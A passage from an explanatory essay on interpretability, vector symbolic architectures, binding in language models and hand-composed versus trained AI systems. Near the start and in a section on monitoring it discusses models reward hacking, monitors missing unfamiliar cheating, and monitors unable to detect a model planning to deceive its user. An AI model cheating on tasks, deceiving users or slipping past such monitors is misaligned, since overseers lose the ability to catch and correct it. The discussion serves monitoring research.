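An incomplete explanation is enough for many kinds of monitoring and diagnosis. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire trained *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's activations, to detect this signal while the model runs. Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy on known examples without explaining the rest of the network, and the probe is useful if it catches cheating that other methods miss.

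Diagnosis works in a similar way. If researchers think a feature causes a behaviour, they can change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, they have evidence about that case even if they understand nothing else in the model.

Showing that a model will never behave in some way is much harder, because any unexplained part might produce the behaviour. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so even on Cammarata's estimate, the unexplained 2% to 4% of poles would number between 65,000 and 130,000. The string-closing circuit needed only 12 nodes. A dense model would probably need more for a similar circuit, but the unexplained poles could still easily include one for an undiscovered behaviour. Neurons whose functions are known could also combine in a way nobody has studied.

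If a monitor flags nothing, the model may not be cheating, or it may be cheating in a way that wasn't in the probe's training data. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activations, but Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

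## Do trained networks build the same kind of code by themselves?

A language model, like a hand-composed system, has to keep track of who did what to whom, but nobody designs how it does this. If training led it to bind roles to fillers and add up the pairs, some of the theorems about vector symbolic architectures might apply to it. Researchers would then know the format of its activations and could calculate how many facts a vector can hold before the model confuses them.

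The format matters for monitoring too. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model planning to deceive its user with a user planning to deceive the model. Both cases involve the same concepts, so a monitor that only lists active concepts can't tell them apart. It would also have to read which role each concept fills.

### Attention as binding

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k<sub>j</sub>* of each token *j* it can see, and outputs a weighted average of the values:

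output = Σ *α<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*, where *α<sub>j</sub>* = e<sup>*q*·*k<sub>j</sub>*/√*d*</sup> / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> e<sup>*q*·*k<sub>i</sub>*/√*d*</sup>

Here *d* is the length of a key. The output goes into the *residual stream*, a running total of every layer's results for each token. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) matches these parts to the operations of a VSA.

| Transformer | VSA | How close the match is |
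|---|---|---|
| Key | Stored role | An analogy, since training need not make keys represent roles |
| Value | Filler | An analogy, for the same reason |
| Query | Role used for unbinding | An analogy |
| Attention weights | Soft unbinding | Exact for a simplified head |
| Residual stream | Bundle | Literally a sum, but not necessarily of bound pairs |

The simplified head uses *q* · *k<sub>j</sub>* itself as the weight, without the exponential or the division. Its output is then

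Σ (*q* · *k<sub>j</sub>*)*v<sub>j</sub>* = (Σ *v<sub>j</sub>* ⊗ *k<sub>j</sub>*)*q*

The part in brackets is one of Smolensky's tensor products, and multiplying it by *q* is his unbinding operation. A real head differs because its exponential gives extra weight to the best match. If three keys have scaled scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first gets 94% of the weight instead of 80%. It also keeps all the keys and values separate instead of adding them into one memory, so the capacity theorems for bundles don't limit how many pairs it can store.

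Dhayalkar says the analogy works best if the keys are nearly orthogonal, each query attends to only a few tokens, and normalisation keeps the vectors' geometry consistent. Real models often don't meet these conditions, because their keys overlap and one head may do several jobs. On this account, interference causes a model to swap two variables, as it would in an overloaded VSA. This is plausible, but the paper only proposes ways to measure how "VSA-like" a head is and reports no experiments.

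### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

The experimental work began with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. An encoder compresses the sequence into a single vector, and a decoder produces the output from it. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, chose a set of possible roles, such as positions counted from the left, and trained a second model to imitate the encoder's vector using

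*M* · flatten(Σ *r<sub>i</sub>* ⊗ *f<sub>i</sub>*)

The second model learned the role vectors *r<sub>i</sub>*, the filler vectors *f<sub>i</sub>* and the matrix *M*. McCoy and colleagues then gave its imitation to the original decoder and measured how often the decoder's output was still correct.

| Task on a list of digits | Positions from the left | Positions from the right | Both positions | No positions |
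|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

The networks learned codes with positions for the three tasks that depend on the order of the digits. For sorting, which doesn't depend on the original order, a code without positions worked almost as well as any other. Four networks that encoded English sentences also came close to a bag of words, perhaps because their training tasks hardly required sentence structure. None of the role schemes closely imitated the networks whose decoder worked from both ends of the sequence.

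Predicting the next word depends heavily on structure, so we might expect language models to learn roles. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted tensor products to Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The roles were subject, verb and object, and the fillers were 77 occupations and five verbs. The fit explained over 60% of the variance in the activations at the full stop, and over 90% in three models built to produce sentence embeddings. The sentences differed in only three words, so the remaining variance must come from errors in the fit or from interactions between the words, which a sum of separate role-filler pairs can't express.

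Zhang and McCoy also used the fit to change the models' behaviour. To replace "actor" with "linguist" as the subject, they adjusted an activation *h* by the difference between the two bound pairs:

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* + *W*((*f*<sub>linguist</sub> − *f*<sub>actor</sub>) ⊗ *r*<sub>subject</sub>)

where *W* is the fitted matrix. The effects of these calculated patches had a correlation of at least 0.9998 with those of ordinary activation patching, across layers and token positions.

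This is good evidence that the contributions of the three words add together. It is weaker evidence for binding, which also requires a word to use the same filler code in every role. The patching fits allowed 128 numbers for each filler and four for each role. With 82 words and three roles, that is enough to give "chef as subject" and "chef as object" completely unrelated vectors. In a more relevant exploratory test, Zhang and McCoy left some word-role pairs out of the training data. The fit still worked for those pairs, which suggests that the filler codes are shared across roles.

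### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, translate a language model's activations into a VSA vector and then query it. They first gave each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 entries, each +1 or −1. For the prompt "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", the target vector is

sign(DENMARK ⊙ KRONE + MEXICO ⊙ PESO)

The translation has several steps:

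1. Take the last token's activations from the second half of the model's layers.
2. Group these into five clusters and add up the clusters' averages.
3. Feed the result to a separate neural network, with 55 to 71 million parameters, trained to output the target vector.
4. Unbind MEXICO from the output and find the most similar concept in the codebook.

The experiment covered six models, from GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to Llama 4 Scout (109 billion). The translation network got about 93% of the entries right. With scrambled activations it got 75%, the score a network would get by always answering −1 if ties in the sum count as −1. On average, the probe's top answer was the missing word in 83% of the analogies, although the models predicted that word next only 35% of the time. In control tests on Llama 3.1, the probe's accuracy was 8% with scrambled activations and 10% with unrelated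 concepts.

Bronzini and colleagues conclude that VSA vectors can faithfully capture what the models represent. But the probe may have learned some of the answers itself. They tested it on new wording, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", but with the same word pairs as in training. A probe that recognised only "Mexico" and the topic of currencies could supply "peso" from its own weights. The controls don't rule this out, because scrambling the activations removes "Mexico" too. In about 2% of cases, the probe returned a word that goes with the key in a different category, which Bronzini and colleagues attribute to memorised associations. Holding out whole word pairs from training would be a better test.

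Even a probe that passed this test would show only that the information is present. The translation network produces bound pairs because its training targets are bound pairs, and it might have learned another format just as well. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that their main method can't test causes. They also tried a two-way version that switched a model's output from one language to another, but it involved single concepts rather than bindings.

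Bronzini and colleagues used a second probe to study wrong answers to 10,000 reading-comprehension questions. When Llama 3.1 answered wrongly, the concepts in its activations became 8.0% less similar to the question while it wrote the answer, compared with 4.8% over all questions. For example, when asked what laboratories try to produce hydrogen from, it answered "water and heat" instead of "solar energy and water", and the probe no longer found "hydrogen" afterwards. They suggest that the model loses track of the question. GPT-2's wrong answers showed no such difference, and in Llama, answer quality correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with the share of question concepts still present. This probe's target vectors were also plain sums of concepts, so the result doesn't concern roles.

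### Causal tests of binding

To find out which code a model uses, researchers have to change the code and see whether the model's answer changes as predicted. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) did this with Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. In a text of the kind they used, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. "Berlin" belongs to the second person and the second relation. They found that two to five directions in the activation of "Berlin" are enough to read both the person's number and the relation's number. Plotted along the top two directions, the activations of words like "Berlin" form a grid, with one cell for each combination of person and relation.

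They then moved the activation of "Berlin" around the grid. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest in the correct cell and fell smoothly outside it. When they changed the relation number in the question from one relation to the next, the model's scores shifted towards the answer in the next cell. Disturbing the activations along the grid reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little or no effect.

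This is strong evidence that the models bind words to roles, at least in short texts of this kind. But the code differs from that of a typical VSA, whose random role vectors are all about equally dissimilar. Neighbouring cells in a grid are close together, so the model should confuse the second person with the third more often than with the tenth, and theorems that assume nearly orthogonal roles wouldn't apply.

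Models may also use several methods at once. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes two alternatives to retrieval by position. In the lexical mechanism, the model looks for the group of words that contains the one in the question, and in the reflexive mechanism, it follows a pointer from the answer word back to itself. For abstract patterns, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al.) describes heads that turn tokens into variables, heads that predict the next variable, and heads that retrieve its value. The last step resembles unbinding, but a capacity theorem for one mechanism would not cover answers that came from another.

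Dawlah and colleagues tested whether a monitor could read roles, meaning who did what, from the *verbalizable workspace*, a small part of a model's activations that researchers can translate directly into words. They used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, in which either could be the one acting. A linear classifier identified the roles with about 98% accuracy from the full activations of three models, but with only 57% to 59% accuracy from the workspace, slightly worse than from a random subspace of the same size. The models represent who did what, but mostly outside the workspace that such a monitor reads.

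The causal results are mixed. Removing ten workspace directions reduced Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions caused almost no damage specific to roles. Qwen3.6-27B showed no such effect, and one of the two tests on Gemma-3-12B was inconclusive because the removal also harmed the model's memory of the people. Pushing activations along a "role" direction changed bindings no more than control pushes did, but the pushes may have been too weak. Dawlah and colleagues checked their editing method by trying to swap one person for another, and it failed on all three models.

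Dawlah and colleagues also found that, at the end of the sentence, a classifier trained on two pairs of people failed on a third. This isn't evidence against binding. In a perfect tensor-product code, swapping the roles of doctor and nurse changes the vector by (DOCTOR − NURSE) ⊗ (AGENT − PATIENT), up to sign. For a driver and a passenger, the change is (DRIVER − PASSENGER) ⊗ (AGENT − PATIENT). If the words are unrelated, these two changes are nearly orthogonal, so a linear classifier that learned the first would do no better than chance on the second. Accuracy was about 28%, well below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to how they set up the test.

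### What a transferred theorem would need

Some guarantees need only limits on similarity, not random vectors. Suppose we knew that a model stored a sentence as the sum of three pairs, *f<sub>i</sub>* ⊗ *r<sub>i</sub>*, with three different words and all vectors of length 1. To find the subject, we score each candidate word *w* by

Σ (*w* · *f<sub>i</sub>*)(*r*<sub>subject</sub> · *r<sub>i</sub>*)

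Let *s* be the largest similarity, in magnitude, between any two different words or any two different roles. The right word scores at least 1 − 2*s*². A wrong word scores at most 2*s* + *s*², even if it is similar to the right word and also fills another role. The right word therefore always scores highest if *s* is below 1/3. With 20 pairs, this limit falls to about 0.14.

If the roles are too similar for this, another method can still unbind them exactly, as Zhang and McCoy note, provided the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. But this method amplifies any noise. For two roles with similarity *s*, the vector that retrieves one and cancels the other has length 1/√(1 − *s*²), or about 7 when *s* is 0.99.

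A random codebook has low similarities by construction. In Bronzini and colleagues' codebook, the similarities average 0, with a spread of about 0.02, but these figures describe the vectors they drew, not those inside the language models. For a trained network, someone would have to measure *s*. A computer can check a codebook completely because the list is fixed, but a model's activations for the same word change with the context. Measurements on sample prompts would support a claim about similar prompts, but a worst-case guarantee would need a bound that holds for every prompt in the specification.

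Larger structures usually need the high-probability theorems, which also assume independence. Interference between learned vectors can add up instead of mostly cancelling, as it did with Leonhart's embeddings, so bounds on individual similarities aren't enough. Researchers would have to bound the total interference directly, along with any part of the activation that the role-filler code doesn't explain. None of the studies above provides such bounds for a language model.

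## How do the two compare in capability and cost?

The capacity theorems can be applied with confidence only to systems designed around them, so it matters what those systems can do. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, allows a fairly direct comparison between these systems and trained networks. It consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives usually about three examples in which an input grid turns into an output grid by an unstated rule. The solver must then produce the exact output for a new input grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising the solution to one doesn't help with another.

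The benchmark should suit hand composition. A grid is already made of symbols (ten colours, at most 30 rows and 30 columns), so a solver can read it without a trained network. People can also usually state the rule in a sentence.

### Representing a grid

In November 2025, Joffe and Eliasmith published what they believe is the first solver for these puzzles to use a VSA. It represents each grid as a set of objects, and each object by three vectors, for its colour, centre and shape.

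The ten colours have unrelated vectors. Positions need something better, because the solver should treat neighbouring pixels as close together. The list encoding described earlier gets position *n* by binding together *n* copies of one vector. This amounts to raising each of its Fourier components to the power *n*, and *n* doesn't have to be a whole number. With one vector X for the horizontal direction and another, Y, for the vertical, the code for a point is

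*φ*(*x*, *y*) = X<sup>*x*</sup> ⊛ Y<sup>*y*</sup>

This is a *spatial semantic pointer*. Nearby points have similar codes. Binding two codes adds their coordinates, so the solver can move an object by binding its position to the code for the distance. The vector for a shape is the sum of its pixels' codes, scaled to length 1, with each pixel's position measured from the object's centre.

### From examples to a program

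The solver first chooses among six definitions of an object, such as "touching pixels of the same colour" and "all pixels of the same colour, wherever they are". It ranks them by similarity, preferring a definition under which each output object closely resembles exactly one input object.

Next the solver looks for actions that turn input objects into output objects, using a language of 11 operations. These include recolouring an object, moving it by a fixed amount, sliding it until it hits something, filling it in, and generating a new object from scratch. For each output object, the solver considers only the most similar input object and only the operations that change the property that differs most between the two.

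Several actions may still fit. In one puzzle, four blocks from a large grid end up in the corners of a small one. Moving a block by (5.5, −1.5) explains one of the eight output objects in the examples, while placing it at (1, 1) explains two. The solver looks for the smallest set of actions that accounts for every output object. This is the hitting set problem again, but the puzzles are small enough that the solver can find an exact solution.

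Finally, the solver has to work out when each action applies. If an action affects only some of the objects, the solver trains a network with a single layer to predict which ones:

probability = *σ*(*s*(*w* · *x* − *b*))

Here *x* is the vector for one property of an object, *σ* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the threshold *b*, the steepness *s* and the vector *w*, which always has length 1. Because *w* uses the same encoding as the objects, a person can interpret it as the typical object the action affects. To choose which property to use, the solver leaves out one example at a time, trains on the others and tests the result on the one it left out.

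The result is a list of rules of the form "if the object is a single pixel and isn't grey, generate a 3-by-3 square". The solver needs no training before it receives a puzzle.

### The solver's scores

| Benchmark | Puzzles | Program reproduces all the examples | Program also solves the new grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort-of-ARC | 1,000 | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| 1D-ARC | 900 | 92.9% | 83.1% |
| ARC-AGI-1, training set | 400 | 48.8% | 10.8% |
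| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation set | 400 | 33.5% | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2, training set | 1,000 | 35.9% | 5.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, evaluation set | 120 | 11.7% | 0.0% |

The first two benchmarks are simplified versions. Every puzzle in Sort-of-ARC involves moving the objects of a certain colour or shape by one pixel. The solver got all the colour puzzles right but only 89% of the shape puzzles, and the encoding explains the difference. Colour vectors are nearly orthogonal, but an O made of eight pixels and a U made of seven of the same pixels would have a similarity of about 0.94 even if the codes for different positions were exactly orthogonal. If the examples contain no U, the solver may mistake a U for an O.

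On 1D-ARC, where each grid is a single row, the solver scored 83.1%, about twice the 42% that GPT-4 averaged when prompted directly. According to Joffe and Eliasmith, it also used a tiny fraction of the computation. But none of the solver's 11 operations is a reflection, so it scored only 12% on puzzles that flip an object, while GPT-4 scored 70%.

On the full ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set of 400 puzzles, the solver found programs that fit the examples for a third of the puzzles but solved only 12. The operation that generates new objects can reproduce almost anything, so the solver often finds a program that fits the examples without capturing the rule.

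### The same benchmark in December 2026

Joffe and Eliasmith described ARC-AGI as unbeaten and extremely difficult for even the most advanced AI. This was already doubtful when they wrote it, and progress in trained models has since put it out of date. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Joffe and Eliasmith put human performance at 85%.

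The benchmark's leaderboard, ARC Prize's *Results*, now has models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tied at 98.5%. It gives no costs, but according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, that model scored 89.0% in July 2026 at only two cents per puzzle.

Two less conventional entries help separate the effect of training from the effect of size. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It learned only from the benchmark's own puzzles, including the examples (but not the answers) in the evaluation set. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which has no neural network and uses evolutionary search to find short, readable programs that fit the examples.

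| System | Kind | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joffe and Eliasmith's solver | Hand-composed | 3.0% | 0.0% | Not given |
| AlexNot | Symbolic, no neural network | Not given | 13.3% | $0.000035 |
| Vakde's transformer | Small trained network | 44% | 7% | About $0.002 (ARC-AGI-1) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Language model | 89.0% | 61.4% | $0.02 and $0.04 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Language model | 98.5% | 93.8% | Not given |
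| Gemini 4 Carbon | Language model | 98.5% | 94.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 | Language model | 98.5% | 95.8% | Not given |

The scores for the first three systems come from the public evaluation puzzles and those for the language models from a semi-private set, so small differences would not be informative, but these are large. Vakde's result counts particularly against hand composition, because learning from few examples is supposed to be hand composition's strength. Unlike Vakde's network, Joffe and Eliasmith's solver starts each puzzle with no training data, but its designers supplied the objects and operations.

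AlexNot is the best result here for explicit design. It costs about a thousandth as much as DeepSeek's model on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger report a score of 31.53% on a contest leaderboard after combining it with the previous year's winning neural system. That system had scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). But trained systems then improved much faster. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% in December.

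Joffe and Eliasmith argued that people solve these puzzles by searching for a program, and one of the leading 2026 entries takes that approach. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write programs, run them on the examples and revise them. The agents scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. Their programs are as explicit as Joffe and Eliasmith's, but a language model proposes them, replacing the earlier system's 11 fixed operations and similarity measure.

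These scores could be the result of years of tuning for one test, which is roughly the view in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Some systems were certainly built specially for the benchmark. Scores also depend on test conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer version made of interactive games with no stated rules, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95% on the leaderboard. With the standard set-up it scored 62.7%, costing $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

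But tuning for coloured grids can't explain the same models' results on other tasks, and hand-composed systems have no comparable results. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions. The conjecture, open since the 1970s, concerns networks of points and lines that stay connected when any one line is removed. It holds that some collection of loops covers every line exactly twice. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In software, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which requires it to operate ordinary computer programs and takes it about 40 minutes per task.

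### Where hand-composed systems hold up

The comparison is closer on small devices. *A Robust and Energy-Efficient Classifier Using Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing* (Rahimi, Kanerva and Rabaey, 2016) describes a chip design that identifies the language of a text. The chip makes a vector for each sequence of three letters, adds the vectors and compares the sum with a stored vector for each language. It was 96.7% accurate, 1.2 points below a conventional method, and used half as much energy. It was still 94% accurate when its memory cells failed at 8.8 times the rate the conventional method could tolerate.

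The algebra explains the last result. If a fraction *p* of the entries in a ±1 vector flip sign at random, the vector's similarity to the original falls from 1 to 1 − 2*p*. With 20% of the entries wrong, the similarity is still 0.6, far above that of unrelated vectors. By contrast, one flipped bit in an ordinary binary number can change its value by half the number's full range.

This tolerance makes VSAs a good match for hardware that computes efficiently but inaccurately. *In-Memory Hyperdimensional Computing* (Karunaratne et al., 2020) describes classifiers run on 760,000 phase-change memory devices, which do arithmetic where the data is stored. The devices are noisy, but the classifiers' accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary software.

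Medical devices often have to learn from very little data, because each patient is different. Burrello and colleagues (2019) built Laelaps, a hyperdimensional seizure detector that learns from one or two of a patient's epileptic seizures. In recordings from 18 patients, it detected 79 of 92 new seizures with no false alarms, and on a small embedded computer it used 1.4 to 2.9 times less energy than the best competing method. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but 18 patients are too few to guarantee the same result in others.

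These savings are useful, but they are factors of two or three on narrow tasks, and some of the competing methods were not neural networks. Low energy use doesn't require hand composition. Blouw, Choo and colleagues (2018) trained a small network to recognise a spoken phrase and ran it on Loihi, Intel's chip for spiking neurons. The network used less energy per decision on Loihi than on any of the four conventional devices they tried, at equal accuracy. The trade-off is worse on images. The digit classifier in *HDTest* was about 90% accurate, whereas small convolutional networks exceed 99%.

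### Why hand composition has not scaled

The limited capacity of fixed-width vectors seems to increase the storage and computation a hand-composed system needs rather than limit what it can do, because a designer can use many small vectors instead of one large one. Suppose a designer stores a text of 100,000 words in a single vector by binding each word to its position and adding the results. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a 1% chance of any error, the bound derived earlier gives about 20 million dimensions. That is more than a hundred times the storage of a plain list, and each cleanup takes about a trillion additions. A transformer avoids the problem because its memory grows with the text.

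Simulating neurons took so much computation that Spaun needed hours to simulate one second. The ARC solver works with vectors directly, but it still scored only 3%. Perception can't explain that score either, because the grids arrive as symbols, though it would explain poor results on photographs.

Joffe and Eliasmith say the solver's main weakness is that it can't invent new kinds of object or action beyond those its designers gave it. It also can't apply two operations to an object in turn, handle an object of more than one colour, or combine several objects into one. A designer could remove each of these limits, but every addition makes the search longer. With 11 operations, there are 1,331 sequences of three for each object, before counting the choices of distance and colour. Joffe and Eliasmith note that languages large enough to solve all the existing puzzles are massive and may still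 fail on new ones.

Training avoids this problem because it changes the representation itself. The solver's small networks learn a prototype within a code for colour, position and shape, so they cannot learn a rule about symmetry or exact size unless shape happens to be a proxy for it. A deep network can develop a feature for symmetry if that reduces its errors, without anyone having to think of it first. A VSA has no comparable procedure for inventing its symbols, except taking them from a trained network.

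### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, describes the same pattern across 70 years of AI research. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and more general methods that could use more computing power overtook these programs. The methods that won in chess relied on massive search, and those that won in Go also learned from self-play. General methods also overtook hand-built knowledge in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work" in the long run, and that researchers should build in only the methods that discover such knowledge, chiefly search and learning.

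Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolutional networks, then the great success of learning in vision, contain the human insight that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the image. He argued that people were still doing design work, but had moved on to designing architectures and collecting data, and that spending more and more on computing was a poor substitute for ingenuity. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, argued in *Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?* that the need for human-designed models depends on how much data there is. Go has exact rules, so a program can generate as many games as training requires, but where data are scarce, human knowledge has to make up for the shortage.

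The history of ARC-AGI supports Sutton more than Welling, even though a benchmark with three examples per puzzle should favour Welling's side. The language models had a great deal of other data to draw on, despite the few examples of each new puzzle. Brooks's point holds up better, since Vakde's small network has a position code designed for grids and a separate learned vector for every puzzle, and would presumably do worse without them. Welling seems right about the seizure detector, since nobody can collect a thousand seizures from a new patient.

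The disagreement is partly about what to design. A rule for what counts as an object is knowledge about the problem, while a convolution is closer to a tool that training can use for many purposes. If that distinction is what matters, designed components like convolution should scale, and Eliasmith's own group has produced a good example.

### A designed memory that did scale

The *Legendre Memory Unit* (LMU) stores the recent history of a signal in a few numbers. Voelker, Kajić and Eliasmith (2019) derived it mathematically in *Legendre Memory Units*, and it grew out of earlier work with the Neural Engineering Framework. To remember the last *θ* seconds of a signal *u* with *d* numbers, the memory *m* follows

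*θ* d*m*/d*t* = *Am* + *Bu*

where *A* and *B* are fixed matrices that the theory supplies. With *d* = 1, this is the synapse equation from the Neural Engineering Framework, and *m* is a running average. With *d* = 2, it becomes

*θ* d*m*<sub>0</sub>/d*t* = −*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub> + *u*

*θ* d*m*<sub>1</sub>/d*t* = 3*m*<sub>0</sub> − 3*m*<sub>1</sub> − 3*u*

To find what the signal was a fraction *r* of the way back through the window, we calculate *m*<sub>0</sub> + (2*r* − 1)*m*<sub>1</sub>.

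Suppose the window is 10 seconds, and the signal has risen by 1 every second and is now 100. Once the memory has settled, *m*<sub>0</sub> = 95 and *m*<sub>1</sub> = −5. Putting these into the two equations gives a rate of 1 per second for *m*<sub>0</sub> and 0 for *m*<sub>1</sub>, as expected for a signal rising at this steady rate. The formula then reproduces the signal exactly, giving 100 for now (*r* = 0), 95 for five seconds ago and 90 for ten seconds ago. Once the effects of the starting state have died away, two numbers can reproduce any straight line, and *d* numbers can reproduce any polynomial of degree below *d*. The memory smooths signals with more wiggles than that.

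Voelker and colleagues put this memory inside a recurrent network that learned what to write into it and how to use its contents. On a test in which a network sees the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time in scrambled order, theirs was 97.15% accurate, compared with about 90% for an LSTM, the standard recurrent network. The memory could also span 100,000 time steps. Chilkuri and colleagues, including Eliasmith, later built language models around it. They reported in 2021 that these models matched transformers while training on a tenth of the text, across a thousandfold range of model sizes.

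*HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020) generalised the derivation, with the LMU's equation as a special case, and led to the *state-space models* that now compete with attention. The mathematics mattered at first. Gu, Goel and Ré recall in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) that replacing a random matrix *A* with one from the HiPPO theory raised accuracy on a digit task from 60% to 98%. Their model, S4, started from such a matrix and adjusted it during training. Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023) then let the input control how quickly the memory fades, and Nvidia has used Mamba layers in its Nemotron language models.

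So a designed component can scale, and the obstacle to hand composition is practical. But little of the original design was left by the time of Mamba. Gu and Dao found that random starting values for the fading rates worked as well as those based on the theory.

The guarantees disappeared in the same order. In the original LMU, *A* and *B* can stay fixed during training, so the theorem about polynomials holds whatever the rest of the network learns. It guarantees that the memory accurately summarizes the signal the network writes into it, but it doesn't cover which signal the network writes or what the network does with it. Similarly, the proof about a stored safety instruction didn't cover what happened after the instruction entered the language model. Once training adjusts *A*, as in S4, the theorem no longer applies.

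A weaker guarantee can still hold after training if designers build it into the model's formula. Mamba multiplies each number in its memory by e<sup>−Δ*a*</sup> at every step. The functions that compute Δ and *a* give only positive results, so this factor is between 0 and 1 for any input and any weights. Old contents can therefore only shrink, which prevents one kind of numerical failure but has no bearing on whether the model's answers are true.

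### Holographic binding inside a transformer

In *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2023), Alam, Raff and colleagues went back to Plate's circular convolution to detect malware, which can require reading a sequence of more than 100,000 bytes. Standard attention compares every pair of positions, or 10 billion pairs for 100,000 bytes.

Their Hrrformer binds each key to its value and bundles all the pairs into a single vector:

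*β* = Σ *k<sub>i</sub>* ⊛ *v<sub>i</sub>*

For each position *t*, the network unbinds *β* with the query *q<sub>t</sub>* and measures how similar the result is to the value *v<sub>t</sub>*. A softmax turns these similarities into weights, which the network applies to the original values. This partly serves as cleanup, since the noisy vector affects the output only through the weights.

The Hrrformer trained up to 280 times faster than a standard transformer on a set of long-sequence tests, in a tenth as many passes through the data, with accuracy close to the best at the time. The capacity theorems would not have predicted that accuracy. If the keys and values were random vectors with 256 entries, a bundle of 100,000 pairs would give a similarity of about 0.003 to the right value, with noise of about 0.06, twenty times larger. Either training produces keys and values that don't interfere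 this much, or the network doesn't need to retrieve individual items, and in both cases the theorems can't be used to predict its accuracy.

The guarantee on the number of operations does carry over. The formula for *β* makes that number grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, whatever weights training produces.

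## Can checkable parts and trained parts be combined without losing the guarantee?

The Legendre Memory Unit and the Hrrformer mix designed and learned operations. Another option is to keep the two separate, so that a trained part does what nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising objects, and passes its results to a designed part that someone can prove correct.

Suppose a trained network identifies each object in a picture correctly 99% of the time, and an exact program adds up the objects' prices. With one object, the total is right at least 99% of the time. With ten objects, the total is guaranteed to be right only when all ten are identified correctly. If the errors are independent, that happens 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 90.4%, of the time. If they may not be independent, we can add the ten 1% error rates to show that the chance of any error is at most 10%, so all ten are right at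 least 90% of the time. The true figure could be as high as 99% if the errors always occur together, for example if the network fails only in fog and then misidentifies every object.

| Objects | All correct, if errors are independent | All correct, whatever the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90% to 99% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0% to 99% |

Assuming independent errors hardly changes the guarantee for ten objects, but it matters a great deal when a designer relies on redundancy. Suppose the network looks at one object three times, with a 1% chance of error each time, and the program takes a majority vote. If the errors are independent, the vote is right 99.97% of the time. Without that assumption, we can guarantee only 98.5%, which is worse than the 99% for a single look. The three error rates add up to 3%, and a wrong vote needs at least two errors, so the vote could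 be wrong up to 1.5% of the time.

All of these are high-probability guarantees, so they assume that the pictures in use resemble those that gave the 99%.

### Programs compiled into transformers

An exact program can also go inside a trained network as weights. Work on this began with RASP, a small 2021 language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. Tracr, a 2023 compiler, turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

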